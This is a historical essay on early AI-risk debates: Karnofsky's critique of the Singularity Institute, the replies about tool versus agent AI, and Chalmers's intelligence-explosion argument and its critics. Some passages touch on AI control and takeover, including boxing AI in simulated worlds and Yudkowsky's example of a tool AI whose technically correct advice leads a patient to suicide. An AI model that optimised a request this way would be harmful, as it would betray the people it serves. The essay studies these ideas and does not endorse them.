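Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking for such signs. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that the risks of AI deserved serious discussion, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. In early 2011 he interviewed some of its staff, who told him that they were trying to publish in academic journals to improve their prestige and their contact with other intellectuals. He was not very impressed by their existing publications because they were in philosophy, which he considered of doubtful relevance. He suggested that people with rare insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless, such as translation software. The staff worried that publishing generally useful knowledge about AI could help someone build a dangerous system first.

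Karnofsky also wanted endorsements from people who understood the field, and the institute could offer a few. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, quoted Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, in an exchange with Karnofsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Looks had told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

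This did not satisfy Karnofsky. In May 2012 he posted a long review on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, in which he advised donors to withhold their money and made three objections to the institute's argument.

He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 per cent even for an AI designed to share human values, because its makers would be relying on a complicated theory that they had no way to test.

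Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent and a tool. An agent works out which action would best serve its goal and carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but only displays the result. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He argued that nearly all software worked this way, so advanced AI probably would too, and that it would be much safer than an agent.

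His remaining objection was that work on Friendly AI would matter only if takeoff was a sudden jump to general superiority. Otherwise, he argued, specialised systems would come first and change the world so much that any earlier theory would be useless. He noted that self-improving programs had produced few explosions so far. He expected the important kind of self-improvement to arrive with strong general AI or after it, by which time people could already be using that AI as a tool.

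Karnofsky wrote that nobody seemed to have argued publicly for the jump. He had read the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and found little in it relevant to his objections. This is strange, because the debate was largely about whether progress would jump. His reaction makes more sense given Muehlhauser's complaint a few weeks later that readers could interpret "every other paragraph" of the debate in five ways and had no references to check.

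The second half of the review was about competence. Karnofsky said that an organisation with such important claims should have won more impressive support if it had argued them well. To him, even its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it. The staff appeared to think themselves unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to confirm this, and he suspected that this belief led them to blame their critics' reasoning when their arguments failed to persuade. They published little for a staff of their size and spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

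### The replies

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with most of the complaints. Where he thought Karnofsky was wrong, he accepted that the institute had not explained why in clear writing. In the comments he was harsher about the institute's past than Karnofsky had been. He had introduced a donor database, a strategic plan and proper bookkeeping, all of which he said he took straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he called the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

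Some LessWrong readers were not surprised either. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a post that reproduced the review's section on competence, called it a good summary of what most people on the site already believed. Another had often heard the opposite there and found the review very persuasive.

Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI did not depend on a fast takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks but would not necessarily do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds that they would, and since it might take decades, it should start early. He added that a transition could be abrupt even without an intelligence explosion. If the hardware for human-level AI came long before the software, people could run billions of copies on existing computers as soon as someone wrote the software. This was a real answer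 to Karnofsky's objection, but it also illustrated his complaint, because the fuller version existed only as an outline by Muehlhauser, Shulman and two others, who had not found the resources to write the paper.

Yudkowsky responded to the point about tools by arguing that "just show people a plan" sounds safe in English but becomes much less so when someone tries to program it. The system needs some standard for choosing which plans to show and how to explain them. In an example suggested by a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies with great confidence that death is near and unavoidable. The patient commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction was correct. Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval, since cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

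Both men thought that designing even a tool would require specialists in AI safety. Muehlhauser added that developers would have strong economic reasons to turn tools into agents, and they have since done so on a large scale.

Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute used 13,940, according to a count Muehlhauser gave in the comments on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*. Karnofsky thanked both men but did not change his recommendation. He said that if the institute's mission was as broad as they now described it, donors should ask for even stronger evidence that its staff were exceptional.

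### What papers were for

Yudkowsky had written his reply in about three weeks. In June 2012 Alyssa Vance cited this speed on LessWrong as one of many reasons academic papers were a bad way to discuss Friendly AI. Ideas that build on one another need quick feedback, Vance argued, but a paper takes months to write and months more to appear. Journals often charged $30 or more for a single article, so people outside universities could not follow the discussion, and hardly anyone inside them read most of it. Vance also thought that academia rewarded conformity.

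Muehlhauser agreed that papers were a poor way to hold a discussion. He had just had a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and two colleagues that covered more than a 20-page paper could. By now he disowned both of his 2011 posts, and he thought papers had other uses. He argued that busy scientists receive many strange theories and ignore those that haven't been submitted for peer review. Writing for journals also forced him to be clear and to cite related work. He said that many of the people then working on risks to humanity's survival had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's two 2008 chapters or a paper by Bostrom.

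His list of purposes did not include producing original research, and he left it out even after noticing the omission. He also said that the institute would take a paper elsewhere if a journal asked for 30 hours of revisions that the institute thought useless. Any author can do this, but academics whose careers depend on particular journals are less free to. The institute could therefore gain the credibility of peer review while deciding for itself which criticisms to accept.

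### The publication record

The institute wrote its early papers on these questions for conferences. In 2009 Shulman and two co-authors presented a short paper in Tokyo on superintelligence and machine ethics. The next year Shulman and FHI's Anders Sandberg considered a scenario in which software limits AI progress while hardware keeps improving, the same scenario Muehlhauser later described to Karnofsky.

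The first journal articles appeared in 2012. Kaj Sotala set out the advantages digital minds would have over human ones, such as the ability to copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom asked what the evolution of human intelligence implies about how hard AI is to build. That year Sotala and FHI's Stuart Armstrong also compared past predictions of when AI would arrive, and found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's.

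Muehlhauser also followed his own advice. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), he and Helm used evidence from moral psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They ended by recommending "ideal preference theories", the philosophers' name for the kind of proposal Yudkowsky had made in 2004. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote another chapter in the same volume. Yudkowsky's main statement on takeoff came out as a technical report in 2013. In 2015, Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for reducing the risk.

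| Year | Authors | Venue | Kind of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton | Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference | Conference proceedings |
| 2010 | Shulman and Sandberg | European Conference on Computing and Philosophy | Conference proceedings |
| 2012 | Sotala | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Refereed journal |
| 2012 | Shulman and Bostrom | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Symposium in a refereed journal |
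| 2012 | Armstrong and Sotala | *Beyond AI*, Pilsen | Conference proceedings |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Chapter in an edited volume |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm | *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer) | Chapter in an edited volume |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | The institute's own technical reports | No outside review |
| 2015 | Sotala and Yampolskiy | *Physica Scripta* | Refereed journal |

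The table lists the main papers by the institute's staff and associates on takeoff and closely related questions. Six of the nine date from 2012 or 2013, when Muehlhauser was in charge. Three appeared in journals, none of them a leading journal of philosophy or AI. *Physica Scripta*, for example, is a physics journal. Review was not always demanding. Muehlhauser recalled that he received a batch of comments on his two Springer chapters, used the helpful ones and ignored the rest, though he thought the process made the chapters much better.

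### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky (2016) listed the risks of advanced AI first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. By then he was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. He gave his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 he had assumed that a really important subject would have recognised experts, and that if none of them supported the institute, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to state. He guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of those arguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's questions or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the questions.

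Karnofsky was most surprised by the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to what the institute had been saying for years, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that giving machines the right values was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and none that he saw from AI researchers used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 finally convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

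Progress in deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also made him doubt that people would be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, as his idea of a tool required. And he thought that MIRI had become better run.

His account supports Muehlhauser's view that presentation matters, since similar arguments were received very differently when an Oxford philosopher made them in a university press book. It provides less evidence about journals in particular. Bostrom's book was also clearer than the institute's writing, and it appeared when AI was advancing quickly and public figures were taking an interest. Experts had no ready reply in 2014, but that is weak evidence that the arguments were right, because most experts had hardly considered the question.

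Karnofsky decided to be slower to treat a lack of expert support as evidence against an idea, and to give more weight to ideas that attracted attention among effective altruists. Their movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it overlaps with LessWrong. The first decision follows from what he had learned, but the second is riskier, because many effective altruists had met these arguments through the same few blogs and authors, so their interest was only partly independent evidence.

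Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this kind of overlap in a 2024 article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argued that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. LessWrong had worked like this from the start, bringing the institute recruits and also carrying much of the criticism of the institute's arguments, including Karnofsky's.

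## David Chalmers's 2010 article

Muehlhauser advised in 2011 that the easiest way to get into a journal was to be a respected academic. One such academic, David Chalmers, had already published a journal article on the institute's main subject. Chalmers directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University and was best known for *The Conscious Mind* (1996), a book about why brain processes come with subjective experience. His 59-page article on the singularity appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2010 and grew out of a talk at one of the institute's events.

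### From the Summit to the journal

The institute billed Chalmers alongside Kurzweil for its October 2009 Summit in New York, as KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that July. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, called him the star speaker of the first day. According to an attendee's blog post, *David Chalmers* (2009), the talk already contained the three-step formal argument. Chalmers also proposed confining AI experiments to closed simulated worlds and giving the AIs no information, so they could not learn enough about people to take over. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported that he rejected brain emulation as the path to superintelligence and preferred evolving programs in a simulation.

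Over the following months he discussed the ideas at several universities and at the West Point military academy. In May 2010 he gave a lecture that already had the article's title, as advertised in Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010). Those he thanked for comments on the paper included Hofstadter, Hutter, and the institute's Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar.

Chalmers later traced his interest to the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI lab at Indiana University. At the time he felt he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself, but he had read about Moravec's version and supposed that others had influenced him. In 1996 he defended the possibility on Australian television in a discussion with Brooks and Lenat. A year later he found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website, together with the idea of combining an intelligence explosion with a speed explosion.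 He was fascinated by the idea that all of human history might converge on a single point, and a little disappointed that later discussions emphasized it less.

In the article, Chalmers cited Yudkowsky on the speed explosion and on the three schools. He also wrote that the institute's *Creating Friendly AI* covered most questions about an AI's values in much more depth than he did. He did not present the main themes as new. He wanted to analyse them more rigorously and bring them to philosophers and scientists, so he wrote the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

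### The premises

For Chalmers, "AI" means artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and "AI+" means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The gap between the two therefore includes much of the human range. With AI++ as his term for superintelligence, the argument has three premises:

1. Equivalence: before long, there will be AI.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
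3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will arrive before too long. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps, but chose the longer period to be conservative. His claim is therefore much weaker than Yudkowsky's in 2008. A takeoff lasting thirty years would be consistent with Chalmers's argument, whereas Yudkowsky had weeks or hours in mind.

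Chalmers also qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one. He did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence, because the argument would then conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If people lacked the ability to build AI at all, for instance, a premise would be false, and this would not count as a defeater. He admitted that some cases are hard to classify. A shortage of resources might mean either that people cannot use an ability or that they never had it.

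### Reaching the human level

Chalmers gave two arguments for the equivalence premise. In one, the emulation argument, he reasoned that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. He argued that people will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to roughly reproduce the behavior of the brain's owner, and that such a simulation would be an AI.

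Several well-known philosophers and scientists had denied that this was possible. The physicist Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that thinking does not consist of following symbolic rules. Chalmers replied that if brains use special physical processes, engineers could build devices that use them too, since an AI need not be a conventional computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The remaining possibility was that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways nobody could reproduce. Chalmers saw little evidence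 for this but did not consider the matter settled.

The other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. One objection is that evolution needed extraordinary luck or a history too complicated to repeat. In 2012, after commentators raised such doubts, Chalmers gave this argument a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

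Neither argument depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers considered emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and thought that only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. On this he did better than Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had expected direct programming to come first. Chalmers also acknowledged that every approach had proved surprisingly difficult.

### Going past it

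The extension premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces the first AI, people will soon improve the method and get AI+. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the main question is whether the method that produces the first AI will be extendible.

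Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that improving them does not produce greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, since, as Chalmers pointed out, better sex does not make babies geniuses. Brain emulation is similarly limited, because a perfect emulation of someone is only as intelligent as that person. Chalmers could therefore use emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible, even though he had rejected it at the Summit as the path to superintelligence. He thought that emulations would help people find an extendible method, for instance by running on faster hardware or by letting researchers experiment on a simulated brain.

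Programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution all seemed extendible to Chalmers, because people had usually been able to improve them. Someone could deny the premise by claiming that humans are at or near the highest possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Either would be a strange coincidence. But the premise also requires that the improvement take only decades, and past success with ordinary software is weaker evidence for that.

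### The induction

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction, a proof that goes from each member of a series to the next. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its human or artificial creator AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. The induction has three steps:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁, by definition.
2. Each machine in the series will, absent defeaters, create another that is more intelligent by at least δ.
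3. A series of such increases eventually reaches superintelligence.

Someone could object to step 3 because adding δ many times might still not produce superintelligence. Chalmers answered that δ can be defined as a ratio instead of a difference, and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creator, the series passes that multiple in the 49th generation.

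The argument depends mostly on step 2, which requires a more intelligent machine to be enough of a better designer to keep the increases in intelligence from shrinking. Chalmers called this assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator can then design something 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its creator could design.

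The table compares steady increases with three ways in which they might shrink. The figures are multiples of the starting intelligence.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 | 107 | No limit |
| 10%, then nine-tenths of the previous gain | 1.9 | 2.6 | About 2.7 |
| 10%, then half the previous gain | 1.2 | 1.2 | About 1.2 |
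| 10%, 10/2%, 10/3%, 10/4% and so on | 1.3 | 1.6 | No limit |

Chalmers used the series in which each gain is half the one before, but gains that shrink much more slowly can also prevent an explosion. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence never triples. In the last row, intelligence grows without limit but takes about 60 billion billion generations to reach 100 times its starting level.

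Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only for one type of machine and for about a hundred generations, as long as that was enough to reach superintelligence. The process could even start below the human level if a less intelligent system were already good enough at improving itself.

Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was brief. He suggested that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to a further increase of more than 10 per cent. He also argued that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. This comparison shows that a small difference in ability can have large results, but the thesis is about how intelligent a designer's creations can be, and Turing's machines were much less intelligent than he was. The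 comparison also doesn't show whether the next increase would be as hard to find as the last.

Chalmers wrote in 2012 that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis and regretted that none of his commentators had focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later made it the main target of his case against the singularity hypothesis.

### Which scale to use

Measuring intelligence in percentages makes sense only on some scale, and Chalmers noted that the success of the argument for an intelligence explosion could depend on which scale is chosen. Any measure that supports the argument almost certainly has an alternative that doesn't.

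Suppose a measure gives humans a score of 100 and every machine scores 10 per cent more than its creator. After 49 generations the score passes 10,000. If each score is replaced with its base-10 logarithm, the machines' abilities are unchanged, but humans score 2 and the 49th-generation machine scores just over 4, so a hundredfold increase becomes a doubling. The percentage gain per generation also shrinks, from about 2 per cent at the start to about 1 per cent at the end.

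Chalmers therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit people's ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for "100 times" to mean far beyond human. This is reasonable, but those judgements come from comparing people, and perhaps animals. They give little guidance about whether one superhuman machine is 10 per cent or 2 per cent more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis requires such comparisons.

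### An explosion without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that a measure that works for humans would work for machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument using two specific abilities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with *G*. *H* is an ability that people care about and that rises with *G*. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning.

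In the formal version, *G*(*x*) is a number that measures how much of the ability system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) is the highest *G* of any system that *x* can create. Two conditions make *G* self-amplifying:

- Humans can create something with more *G* than they have, so *G*′(us) > *G*(us).
- Among the systems that follow from us, if *a* has more *G* than *b*, then *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) is at least as large as *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

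Let δ now be the ratio of the first machine's *G* to ours. By the second condition, that machine can create one whose *G* is at least δ times its own, and so on, until *G* passes any given level. The link between *G* and *H* can be much looser, as long as a high enough level of *G* always brings any given level of *H*. For instance, if δ were 1.1 and a hundredfold increase in *H* required a thousandfold increase in *G*, that increase in *H* would take 73 generations instead of 49.

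*H* need not rise in the machines that design the others. Chalmers doubted, for example, that better designers would be happier, but found it more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. If they chose to do so, happiness could explode as a by-product.

This version answers critics who reject a single, general intelligence, and it makes clear that an explosion in one ability need not bring one in others. It still needs the proportionality thesis, because its second condition is that thesis applied to *G*. The problem of scale also returns, because Chalmers's basic definition requires only that a measure of an ability rank systems correctly. The logarithm of a programming score would give the same ranking but different ratios, and the second condition might then fail. Chalmers suggested in passing that one might also require the numbers to match real degrees of the ability,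 but he did not say how to find such numbers.

### How speed changes the timescale

Chalmers treated the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as independent. Machines could keep getting faster without becoming more intelligent, or keep becoming more intelligent without faster hardware.

Gains in intelligence and speed are much more powerful together. Suppose each generation takes two years of the designers' own working time, and each new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast as the last. At a constant speed, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold increase in intelligence would take 98 years. If speed doubled with each generation, they would take almost exactly four years, because each generation would take half as long as the one before.

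Physics would not allow 49 doublings of speed, which would make the last machine over 500 trillion times as fast as the first, but far fewer would be enough. If speed stopped rising after ten doublings, at about 1,000 times its original level, the other 39 generations would take only about a month in total. Limits on speed would therefore barely delay the explosion, as long as the gains in intelligence did not shrink and all the work sped up as much as the thinking. The second condition is doubtful, because building a chip factory or running a physical experiment takes time, however fast the machines think.

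The proportionality thesis does not specify a timescale. Chalmers justified the words "soon after" in his third premise by assuming that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. He also thought that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion even if returns diminished.

### What could prevent it

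Chalmers used the restated argument to classify the possible obstacles. Structural obstacles would mean that no ability is self-amplifying in the required way. Intelligence might have an upper limit near the human level, humans might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or, most seriously in his view, returns might diminish. He also discussed whether a search by small improvements could get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though better designs exist. He replied that a mind can be improved in enormously many directions, and that designers can foresee a much different, better design and move directly to it.

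A different kind of obstacle is that abilities might not be correlated, so machines could keep improving at programming without getting much better at science, politics or war. Chalmers thought this was an open question but expected enough abilities to improve together for the result to matter.

He then turned to situational defeaters, which include disasters and shortages of energy or money. He noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but expected the available energy to last for many generations of AI+. Motivational defeaters arise when people or machines could continue but do not want to, or when someone stops them. For example, AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. A single AI+ that wanted to build better ones could overcome this if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to block it if it came later.

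Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, though they were far from certain to do so. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to stop AI development because of the risks, they agreed that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to develop AI first.

This part of the article limits what the argument can predict. Chalmers concluded that superintelligence would come within centuries if nothing interfered, but he did not estimate how likely that condition was. He thought the singularity deserved serious attention regardless, because even a small chance of such an important event would justify the work. Much of the rest of the article is about how to make the outcome good and whether people could survive by uploading their minds to computers.

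### His forecasts since 2010

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He considered software the main bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore distrusted forecasts based on improving hardware.

Progress has since been faster than he expected. In November 2022 he told a leading AI conference that there might be serious candidates for conscious AI within a decade, even if human-level AI had not arrived. In the same talk he compared the language model GPT-3 to a sophisticated child. He published the talk as *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers 2023), with an afterword written eight months after the conference. There he wrote that GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, often performed like a knowledgeable young adult, and that it was reasonable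 to shorten expected timelines. In StarTalk's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness with David Chalmers* he agreed that his ten-year estimate was shrinking. That estimate was about conscious AI, however, and he has long distinguished consciousness, which a mouse may have, from intelligence, which a machine may have at a high level without being conscious.

Chalmers discussed AI's intelligence again in MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), a podcast interview released on 2 June. According to a transcript by a GitHub user, ry (2026), in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?*, he said that as a student he would have thought human-level AI might be a hundred years away, and that people were now asking whether it could arrive in five. He said AI systems were already at least as good as an average human at mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy. He said they would "definitely" match or surpass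 the best humans at many of these tasks, but gave no new date.

The 2010 article defines AI by comparison with an average human, so on these tasks machines had reached that standard well before 2040. Whether they had reached it overall depends on how one combines their strengths and weaknesses into a single measure. Because of this difficulty, Chalmers wrote a version of his argument that doesn't use such a measure. His doubts about hardware also look weaker now. In the same interview, he said that the image-recognition system that began the current wave of progress in 2012 had much the same architecture as earlier ones and differed mainly in computing power.

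## The 2012 journal symposium on Chalmers's article

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's article across two issues, and Chalmers wrote a long reply. Uziel Awret, the guest editor, recalled in his *Introduction* (2012) that the idea came up at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, where Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity. Awret invited some of the commentaries and received others as submissions.

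### The authors and their attitudes

In his reply, Chalmers counted nine philosophers and eight AI researchers among the 28 authors. The other eleven included a neuroscientist, a physicist, a psychologist, two writers, Hanson, and Carl Shulman, the only author from the Singularity Institute. Chalmers also sorted the papers roughly by attitude to an intelligence explosion. The table combines his two lists. Its first column of figures counts papers and the others count authors. The totals differ because two papers had two authors each.

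| Attitude to an intelligence explosion | Papers | AI researchers | Philosophers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought it likely | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Sympathetic | 11 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sceptical | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Not classified | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the eight AI researchers were at least sympathetic, while no philosopher called an explosion likely. The contributors were not a random sample, so these counts are weak evidence of opinion in either profession. The three AI researchers in the top row, Kurzweil, Hutter and Schmidhuber, had all been on the programme of the 2009 Singularity Summit, where Chalmers first gave his talk.

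Only about twelve papers dealt mainly with whether AI or an intelligence explosion would happen. The others discussed how to handle one, what it would be like, consciousness, personal identity, or links with science fiction and theology. In *Satori Before Singularity*, for example, Shanahan (2012) accepted for the sake of argument that human-level AI would lead to superior successors. He suggested that such a successor might be free of the human habit of dividing the world into subject and object, a view he found in Wittgenstein and Buddhism. Chalmers observed that Shanahan's superior machines shared Shanahan's philosophy, and joked that by the same reasoning they would share his own.

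Two authors thought people should discuss other problems instead. The AI researcher Drew McDermott was more worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett about society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it, which would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

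### What a machine might lack

Three of the sceptics thought AI would leave out something essential to human intelligence. According to Awret, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is not computational, and that values, understanding and wisdom depend on consciousness. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn held that information depends on its context, which makes intelligence hard to define. The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that intelligence depends on a rich exchange between the senses, the body and the outside world, so it could not arise in a closed system.

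Chalmers answered that none of his premises equates intelligence with information processing. The steps still follow if a reader replaces "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. If intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give the AI a robot body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. He conceded that the second option might take more computing power than simulating the brain alone.

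His reply is a good answer to the claim that AI is impossible, but it leaves open how fast a takeoff would be. If an AI has to learn by acting in the physical world, faster hardware does not make the results of its actions arrive sooner, and its designers have to wait for those results before they can improve it. Critics from cognitive science raised a similar objection in 2017. However, systems trained mainly on text have since learned much more without bodies than Heylighen's view would suggest, although people with bodies wrote the text.

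Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to emerge from a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain". This would be a distributed takeoff, so his position was closer to Hanson's in 2008 than calling him a sceptic suggests.

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that AI was still very far from human level and that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that he had allowed centuries for AI to reach that level. He said self-knowledge was unnecessary because people could copy a brain without understanding it, or let machine learning and artificial evolution find designs that nobody had worked out in advance. He was right about machine learning, which has produced today's leading systems even though people still lack complete self-knowledge.

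The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to refute Chalmers with the theory of computation. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and mathematicians have proved that no Turing machine can solve certain well-defined problems. Bringsjord argued that a machine with this limit can never create one without it, so a series of machines that begins with ordinary AI cannot reach superintelligence. He also held that humans do not have this limit, in which case AI could not even match them.

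Chalmers replied that intelligence, as people usually understand it, does not depend on this classification. If humans are subject to the limit, then mice, apes and Einstein all are, and there is no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of the range. If human brains are beyond the limit, engineers could presumably build machines that are too, which was also his answer to Penrose. The first reply is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument, because a machine could be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice without solving any problem that Turing machines cannot.

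Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, doubted that people would soon be able to copy anything as complex as the brain. Chalmers responded with a schedule he admitted was a rough guess: this century for cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its environment. The schedule makes his first premise easier to defend by making it very weak. If human-level AI arrived only after three centuries, the argument would be of little practical interest to readers in 2012.

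### What evolution shows about the difficulty of AI

Chalmers had also supported his first premise with an argument from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012), the institute's one contribution to the symposium, examined a gap in this argument.

In a universe with a million planets that have life, human-level intelligence might evolve on nearly all of them or on just one. In either case, anyone intelligent enough to look into the matter would find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, so we cannot infer from finding this on Earth which kind of universe we live in. Shulman and Bostrom called this an observation selection effect. In their more extreme case, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence, and the inhabitants of such a planet would still find that evolution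 had succeeded there.

How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question in philosophy, which they introduced with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one in a hundred is if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The other approach adds the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers.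 This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our own evolution is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because observers would find that they had evolved whether it was easy or hard. Adding the self-indication assumption makes our evolution overwhelming evidence. In the extreme case above, the update multiplies the odds of the easy hypothesis over the hard one by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even if all other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard hypothesis was false. They recognised that many people would object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological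 evidence.

They therefore also looked at animals such as octopuses and crows. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in these other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and use tools. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolution has thus produced complex learning and tool use several times from a very simple starting point.

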